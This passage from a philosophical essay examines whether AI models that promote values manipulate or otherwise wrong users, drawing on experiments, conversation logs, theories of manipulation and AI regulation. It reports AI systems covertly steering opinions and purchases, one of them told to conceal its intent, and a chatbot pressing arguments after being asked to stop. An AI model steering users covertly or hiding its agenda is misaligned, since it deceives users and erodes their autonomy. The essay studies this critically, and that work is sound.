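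In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose autocomplete suggestions favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. This happened even to the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions, and reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others straight afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American that "nothing helped". Most people thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers did not test how long the change lasted.

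People kept their new opinions after learning of the bias, but this does not show that they endorsed them. Someone who denies that she was influenced has not considered whether to accept the influence. The result also reveals a gap in how we judge respect for rational agency. One question used for this is whether an influence would stop affecting a person who knew about it. The suggestions still affected people who had heard a warning, so they would pass if judged by that question alone. But people can hear that an assistant is biased without believing that it is changing their own minds. A good test of disclosure would show each person which suggestions she saw and how her answers had changed before asking what she thinks.

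Labels may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to receive. With a traditional search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when an AI steered them towards one. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the AI's effect, and when the researchers told the AI to conceal its intent, people detected it less than 10% of the time. Choosing a book is not a change of values, but good advice can't explain why people favoured the sponsored books, because the researchers picked them at random and they were no better suited to readers than the rest.

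What people report also depends on how researchers ask. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), most people rated manipulative agents as helpful, but researchers did not ask them directly about hidden motives. Even so, between 13% and 29% of those who discussed money with a manipulative agent said unprompted that they had noticed signs of a hidden motive, and nobody said this of a neutral agent. Among those who discussed emotional matters with a manipulative agent, fewer than one in ten mentioned such signs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that reveals manipulative tactics during the conversation, and uses changes in belief to judge whether this protects people. A smaller change would suggest that the influence had depended on concealment, but it might also mean that the warnings made people distrust everything the chatbot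 told them, including its good arguments.

### Moral advice

Experiments on moral advice come closer to measuring influence on values. Landes and colleagues found that good reasons did not make an AI's advice more persuasive. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep an agreement to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would sell for $300 online. In the experiment that varied the reasons, 663 people gave an answer and then read advice to take the selfish option. Advice that repeated the facts of the case but gave no reasons moved answers about 7 points toward that option on a 100-point scale. Advice with absurd reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, moved answers about 7 points away from it.

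In another of their experiments, with 490 people, the chatbot first gave some of them useless advice about other problems. These people trusted it less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers just as much. Landes and colleagues think people check that a piece of advice seems good enough and then defer to it. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that reread the dilemma without a recommendation, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

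Other evidence is mixed. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) supports the view that people don't need an argument to be influenced. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, an AI's unexplained recommendations had less effect than those with reasoning, which influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans. But people may have been impressed by the reasoning without weighing it. In interviews, many who had seen it mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority.

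*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used a chatbot as a supposedly neutral ethics coach and measured changes in both directions. The average rating of how immoral an event was rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 9 when the chatbot argued for stricter judgement, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Averaging the changes across all participants would have partly cancelled them out.

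The experiment was small: 53 people took part and 47 returned. The chatbot also pushed every rating toward the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Their evidence that people were unaware of the influence is weaker. They inferred it because people found this chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing, but people can like someone even when they notice him trying to change their minds.

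### Records of real conversations

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and told the AI which side to take. Records of ordinary use don't have this limitation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They regard a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This is close to judging influence from the target's own standpoint. They say an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower her "however well-intentioned" it is.

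Since conversations seldom reveal what a user values, Sharma and colleagues mainly looked for the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this meant conversations in which a user let the AI make moral judgements for her. Severe cases occurred in one in ten thousand to one in a thousand conversations. In a typical case, a user kept asking whether she or her partner was in the wrong, and Claude confidently called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

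Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. The distorted actions included sending messages that Claude had drafted, which users then regretted with remarks like "it wasn't me". They detected no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method relied mostly on what users said in the same conversation. Users may come back to complain about a message they regret sending, but they may not see a change in their own values as something to regret. Users' approval is not a reliable check either, because they rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average.

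Chat logs are most useful for studying the means of influence. An observer can read what the AI told a user, check whether it was accurate, and see whether she asked for the AI's opinion and whether it pressed her after she disagreed. With enough logs, researchers could also compare what the AI tells different people about similar quarrels, which would give some indication of its own view. But a log doesn't show what the user valued beforehand, what she would have thought without the conversation, or what she thinks a month later.

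### What people call manipulative

Surveys can show how people use the word "manipulative", which bears on whether a standard fits the clear cases. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK about 42 influence techniques. Participants saw persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful. This counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence and supports accounts that include open pressure, such as Hansel's sulk. However, the study groups manipulation with coercion, which is usually obvious to its victim, so coercion may account for some of the result.

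*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* examines what makes an influence seem "undue". Each participant imagined either that someone had influenced their vote for mayor or that a phone app had led them to eat more healthily. The researchers varied whether the influence was rational and whether the participant had authorised it in advance. These two factors correspond to philosophers' disagreements over whether non-rational influence is always suspect and whether someone may use tricks on a person who asked them to.

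Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, studied cases in which a third party puts someone in a situation where she does something immoral. They found that the third party's intentions affect how people morally judge the person who acted, and they attribute this to a change in how people reason about causes. The finding concerns how much people blame that person, not whether they call the influence manipulative.

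None of these studies varies whether the influencer believes what he says, which is what Noggle's standard depends on. An experiment could show everyone the same speech by Irving, but tell half of them that he thinks Tonya ought to feel guilty and the other half that he thinks her holiday is perfectly reasonable. If both groups found him equally manipulative, Noggle's standard would poorly match how people ordinarily use the word "manipulative". The experiment could also vary whether Tonya plans to do something seriously immoral, and replace Irving with a chatbot to see whether people care less about sincerity when the influencer is a machine.

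### A study that could separate the standards

To separate the four standards, researchers need a value on which people differ and the AI has a stable view, such as how much weight to give animal suffering when choosing food.

1. Researchers describe each participant to the assistant in many separate conversations and ask what weight would be right for her. They keep only participants for whom it answers consistently.
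2. Several weeks before using the assistant, participants rate the weight themselves, describe their related values, and say which ways of changing their minds they would object to.
3. A separate group with similar starting values discusses the question for several days, with balanced information and no AI. Their conclusions provide an estimate of what the participants' own values support.
4. Judges first list the qualities that they think improve a moral sensibility and then say what weight is fitting. Other judges read the conversations without learning how participants' ratings changed, and assess the method.
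5. The researchers randomly decide whether the assistant argues for a higher or a lower weight, and whether it tells the participant what it is trying to do.
6. A month later, the researchers show half the participants exactly what the assistant did and why. Everyone rates the weight again and chooses real meals, and those who know what happened say whether they accept how their minds were changed.

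The table shows four invented participants. Each starts at 4 and ends at 6, so an ordinary experiment would record the same change for all of them.

| Participant | Weight the assistant thinks right for her | Weight her own values support | Weight the judges think fitting | Method | Standard that objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 8 | 7 | Open | Influencer's ideals |
| Bea | 8 | 2 | 7 | Open | Target's standpoint |
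| Cleo | 8 | 8 | 3 | Open | Improved sensibility |
| Dora | 8 | 8 | 7 | Hidden | Rational agency |

Ada's assistant argues for a higher weight than it thinks is right for her, but it tells her which way it is trying to move her. Dora's assistant hides its aim, which violates the rational-agency standard if knowing the aim would have weakened the assistant's influence on her. The judges who assess methods might also object to Dora's case.

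The figures for what each woman's own values support are the least certain, because they come from other people's discussions. The study would therefore be more reliable for estimating how often an assistant leads a certain kind of user astray than for settling any one user's complaint. The judges' figure depends on who the judges are, so the researchers would have to report how the results change with a different panel.

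Disclosure would be most informative if it changed people's answers. If participants like Dora went back to 4 when they learned what the assistant did, its influence probably depended on concealment. If they stayed at 6, they might have accepted the arguments, or the disclosure might have failed as it did with the writing assistants. It would help here to look at which methods they had earlier said they would object to, because the assistant had no chance to influence those statements.

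The study would also be hard to run ethically. It would deliberately try to change people's values, sometimes by hidden means, and telling them afterwards might not undo the change. Researchers could ask for consent in advance, as Velez and colleagues did when they told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. But people who expect hidden persuasion may guard against it, and the study would then underestimate its effect on people who don't expect it.

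## Wrongs of sincere value promotion that are not manipulation

Suppose the meal-planning assistant argues openly and honestly that animal suffering deserves an 8. After a week the user tells it that she has heard enough, but it keeps adding a new argument to every menu. The arguments are good, she can check them, and she loses nothing by ignoring them, so the assistant meets the rational-agency standard. She still has grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want them. His influence is excessive, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation.

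Noggle allowed that sincere counsel could be pushy, cruel or culpably mistaken. These criticisms rest on different assumptions. The user can show that the assistant is pushy by pointing out that she asked it to stop. But to show that its values are culpably mistaken, she seems to need a standard for values, which is what she and the assistant disagree about.

### Whether manipulation is a wrong of its own

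Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not a separate wrong. In her summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, which holds that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning.

*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) recounts the cases Gibert uses against this view. A saleswoman shows a customer suits first so that he will be willing to pay more for a tie. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who will charm the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping he will take bad risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. All of them make someone reason worse, yet Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anyone, even slightly. On her alternative, the Reductive View, manipulating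 a person is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference. For example, a negotiator may flatter his counterpart but may not bring up sensitive facts about him to make him too ashamed to bargain well.

If Gibert is correct, Tonya has to name the right that Irving infringed. He might have infringed a right not to be misled when he hid his commission, but it is hard to think of a right he infringed by honestly describing the famine.

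Parmer objects that Gibert chooses rights to fit the cases. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue doesn't want him. Gibert says Molly wrongs Tom by violating his right not to be misled. But she offers no general theory of such rights, and Parmer doubts that any theory could include this right without also including a right against manipulation. Parmer adds that people constantly complain about manipulation as such, and that Gibert needs to explain why they are all mistaken about what wronged them.

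Parmer also thinks that the examples from sport and business prove little. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but nobody infers that knocking people out is harmless elsewhere. Boxers give up their claim against being knocked out when they enter the ring, and negotiators may similarly give up a claim against manipulation. Gibert had argued that negotiators who gave up this claim would have to put up with any manipulation, including the shaming. Parmer answers that someone who lets you into her house has not given you permission to destroy her property. This seems right. The shamed negotiator can still complain that the other side violated his privacy.

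Massimo Renzo criticises Gibert from another direction. His paper "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (Free & Equal, 2025) defends a new version of the view she rejects, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning. According to the abstract of his NUS Law talk of the same title, Renzo first describes how a well-functioning autonomous agent exercises her practical agency, then argues that manipulation interferes with this in a distinctive way that neither deception nor coercion fully captures. On his view, a list of the other rights Irving infringed would be incomplete, because Irving also used Tonya's own judgement against her.

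Gibert and Renzo disagree about whether manipulation adds anything to the other wrongs, but they can both accept that influence may wrong people without manipulating them. Their dispute matters less for an honest AI than for a dishonest one. Gibert's approach is also useful because the person complaining has to say what she had a claim to. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can't simply list rights, though, and has to base each claim on something else, such as what users value, the rules people share, or respect for agency.

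### Power that users cannot check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if he never does. Pettit calls this condition domination. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live pleasantly, but only while the master's mood lasts.

The meal-planning assistant's user may be in a milder version of this situation. Suppose she gets nearly everything she knows about food from the assistant. Its developer could change the weight the assistant gives to animal suffering from 8 to 2 in an overnight update, and she would gradually hear different arguments without learning why. Even if the developer never does this and every argument she hears is honest, she still depends on the developer's goodwill. Noggle counts persuasion as a form of power, alongside manipulation and coercion, so honest persuasion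 doesn't remove this worry.

The best reply is that being able to persuade people is different from being able to impose on them. Unlike the slave, who cannot leave, the user can close the app, ask a friend or buy a cookbook. People have long relied on newspapers and doctors whose opinions they couldn't fully check. This reply is strong when users have alternatives and can tell when they need them, so it is weaker if they cannot see that the assistant has changed or if rival assistants share its values. Published notices and outside audits would help users see changes, and letting them set the weight themselves would help with both problems.

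Irving has almost no power of this kind over Tonya, who can shut the door on him, but a newspaper owner has more. People already consider power when they judge influence, so they often judge the weak less harshly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Patricia Greenspan on the argument that women may manipulate when they cannot act openly to achieve their ends. It also quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who sees manipulation by prisoners as a "low-key way of fighting back". A company that advises millions of people can hardly use weakness as an excuse.

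People can object to unchecked power without assuming moral facts. Most people dislike being at someone else's mercy, which gives them reason to demand a check on the developer, whatever they think about animals. A user who doesn't mind has no complaint based on her own values, though other members of her society may still want the check.

### Roles, trust and hidden agendas

Greenspan suggests that manipulation is immoral when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and that these terms vary between relationships. The idea also applies to honest influence. A campaigner who knocks on a door and argues for vegetarianism is doing what people expect of a campaigner. An accountant who makes the same arguments at every appointment is abusing the client's time and trust. The assistant is more like the accountant, because the user asked it for menus.

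Some defenders of the adversarial legal system argue that courts see more evidence when each side may favor its own case, because each side looks for what the other left out. Parmer, who discusses this argument in connection with competitive conventions, doesn't endorse it, but even if it is right, it depends on there being an opposing side. When an assistant argues for its own values in a private conversation, only the user can argue back, and the user may have come for help with something unrelated.

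However, nobody has settled the terms of a relationship with an AI assistant, and people expect different things of it. A rule of silence would also have drawbacks. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as one extreme in how people influence others. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, such as failing to stop a guest from driving home drunk. An assistant would show that vice if it noticed a dangerous gap in the user's diet and said nothing because she had asked only for recipes. A dietitian would mention the gap and might also ask once whether the client cares about how farmers treat animals, but would overstep the role by campaigning on the subject.

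An observer can judge whether a chatbot has breached its role from ordinary facts about what the developer promised, what the user asked for and what people generally expect. The role's terms become stricter as the relationship becomes closer, so a developer that markets a chatbot as a friend invites users to hold it to a friend's standards, which include not treating them as potential converts.

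Hidden agendas are a related problem. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) make "Testimonial Honesty" one of two conditions for non-manipulative influence, and propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Yet a hidden agenda can be objectionable even when disclosing it would have made no difference. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest source of protein. The assistant correctly recommends lentils, as it would have done anyway, but it also has an undisclosed aim of keeping her off chicken. She would have bought the lentils even if she had known, but she might still have wanted to know. Similarly, patients may want to know that their doctor owns shares in the company that makes a drug, even if it is the best drug for them, so that they can decide for themselves how far to trust the advice.

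The assistant need only disclose values that bear on the request and that the user wouldn't guess. No adviser could list all their values, and users wouldn't read a long statement of an assistant's moral opinions. A campaigner discloses the relevant values by wearing a badge, and if he takes it off, he wrongs people in the same way as an assistant that doesn't disclose its values. Enough people want to know who is advising them, and why, to support a shared rule of disclosure. Respect for agency also supports the rule, because people use this information to decide how closely to check what they hear.

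### Taking advantage of dependence

Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening because he has nobody else. The chatbot sincerely believes that factory farming is a great evil. One night it tells him so and asks him to sign a petition. It doesn't threaten to leave or sulk, and it would treat him the same if he refused. He signs because he can't bear to disappoint it.

He could have known what the chatbot was doing, assessed its reasons and refused, so it is not clear that anyone manipulated him. His complaint, or his daughter's on his behalf, is that the chatbot took advantage of his loneliness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists social and emotional desperation among the things that make people vulnerable to pressure. The chatbot benefited from pressure it did not create. The case resembles Janice's when her father takes advantage of her sincere deference.

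Almost any conviction can look like a symptom of dependence to someone who doesn't share it. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who called various sales practices manipulative. She thought they inferred manipulation from the fact that consumers made choices the two economists would not have made, and she accused them of contempt for people poorer than themselves. The widower may have cared about animals all his life. If his daughter dismisses his signature as the chatbot's doing because she eats meat, she disrespects him.

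It is therefore better to judge how the influencer uses the dependence than what the dependent person concludes. A chatbot takes advantage of the lonely man if it makes its requests late at night, when he is saddest, or discourages him from joining a club where he might meet people. It probably doesn't if it raises the petition in the afternoon and suggests that he ask his daughter what she thinks. The word "exploitation" usually implies an unfair advantage, and judging fairness could bring back the kind of moral question an observer wants to avoid. She can instead ask whether the man, when he was not lonely, would have objected to anyone making requests of him when he was.

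Door-to-door campaigners seldom have the opportunity to commit this wrong, because they meet people too briefly. Carers, teachers and priests do, and most of their professions have rules about it. The wrong depends on the influencer's position in a person's life, and scale makes it worse only because one developer may hold that position in many lives at once.

### Carelessness about one's own values

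Noggle's remark that a sincere racist's views are "culpably false" appears to require a moral fact that makes them false. But someone can be careless about her values whether or not they are false. Suppose the managers of the plant-based meat company sincerely believe in the 8 that they train their assistant to hold. They have never asked whether they would believe it if they sold beef, looked for the best arguments on the other side, or checked what biologists know about which animals feel pain. A critic who agrees with the 8 can still say that they took too little care before teaching it to others.

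Unlike Klenk's negligent manipulator, who is careless about his method, these managers may insist that their assistant use only good arguments, but they are careless about what it argues for.

Hardly anyone can fully justify their deepest values, though, and a rule that only people who had done so could advocate anything would silence nearly everyone. Abolitionists, for example, campaigned without a complete moral theory. A more reasonable rule would require care in proportion to influence. We expect little care from someone giving opinions in a pub, more from a newspaper, and still more from a company whose opinions reach millions of people who didn't ask for them. The company also has less excuse for carelessness. Irving would find it painful to ask whether a year of commissions had shaped his views, but a developer can hire outsiders to ask the same question about its training data.

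A critic can show most of this using the managers' own standards, since they would presumably want a rival that sold beef to examine its assistant's values. If the managers have no such standards, she can still appeal to the rules other people use to assess advisers with a financial interest. Human campaigners often commit this wrong too, usually with less effect.

### One adviser for millions

An assistant can treat every user well and still change society, a case that none of the complaints so far covers. Suppose its users give animal suffering weights from 0 to 10, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The assistant argues honestly with each user and moves her weight halfway to 8. The average rises to 6, the standard deviation falls to 1, and the weights now range from 4 to 9. Real users would respond less uniformly, but experiments suggest that AI can shift opinions in a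 single conversation.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs people who think and live differently, because their example shows others what might be wrong with the accepted opinion. A user who gave animals a 2 might have had a good reason nobody else had thought of, and one who gave them a 10 might have been ahead of her time. Agreement among a thousand people is also much weaker evidence for a view if they all talked to the same assistant than if they reached it independently. If the assistant is wrong, everyone who listened to it will be wrong in the same direction.

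It is hard to say whom this wrongs. Each user heard good arguments and made up her own mind, and nobody has a right to have strangers keep disagreeing with her. Gibert's view traces the wrong of manipulation to the rights of its target, so it can't identify who is wronged here. The harm is to the community, which becomes less able to notice its mistakes.

A defender of the assistant can say that not all diversity is worth keeping. Few people regret that opinion on slavery is less varied than in 1800. Television and national newspapers also made people more alike. And an assistant may introduce someone in a small town to ideas she would never otherwise have met. A realist can go further and say that convergence on the truth is good.

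Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still welcome convergence on what she values, but she also has a reason to want diversity, even on subjects where she feels sure. If a moral error is a view that an improved sensibility would correct, as Blackburn thinks, she needs people who might show her how to improve, and an assistant that has brought everyone round to her present opinion has removed many of them. This reason will not persuade someone who cannot imagine being wrong.

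Irving could not cause this problem even if he campaigned every day of his life. A thousand campaigners might not cause it either, because they would work for different causes, whereas a thousand copies of one assistant all push people in the same direction. The remedy therefore depends less on how any one conversation goes than on whether there are several assistants with different values, and whether each offers its opinions unprompted or only when asked.

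### What current rules cover

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm results or is likely.

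The law requires less intent than Noggle does. The distortion may be "the objective, or the effect" of the technique, and the recitals explain that the provider need not have intended significant harm. Sincerity is therefore no defence for a company whose system deceives people into harming themselves. Intent still matters somewhat, because the first clause covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the article doesn't specify whose purpose counts when a system has learned a technique in training. The clause on vulnerability doesn't use "purposefully" or any similar word.

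Article 5 covers few of the wrongs in this section. An assistant that argues honestly does not impair anyone's ability to decide, and a user who gives up chicken has not suffered significant harm. The clause on vulnerability comes closest to covering the widower's case, but loneliness alone may not count as a specific social situation, and signing a petition did him no harm. The article does not address unchecked power over honest advice, careless values or the loss of diversity. These gaps are understandable, because a criminal-style prohibition with heavy fines has to target conduct that a court can identify. Courts can apply most of the article without settling any moral question, since they can treat "significant harm" as a legal threshold.

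The companies' own rules go further. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution addresses hidden agendas by treating influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test much like the one for the widower. Claude should also keep to something like professional reticence on contested political questions. One reason the constitution gives for care is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society as a whole.

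OpenAI takes a different approach. Versions of its Model Spec from 2025 prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that the model should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. By this rule, an assistant that kept arguing about animals after the user had asked it to stop would be failing at its job, however good its arguments were. The rule also offers some protection for diversity, because a system that serves each user's values is less likely to replace them with its own.

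Neither document does much about unchecked power. Both companies can rewrite their rules, as OpenAI has just done, and users have no vote. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare them with what the models do. But a user who objects to a new version can only complain or switch to an assistant whose rules another company wrote.
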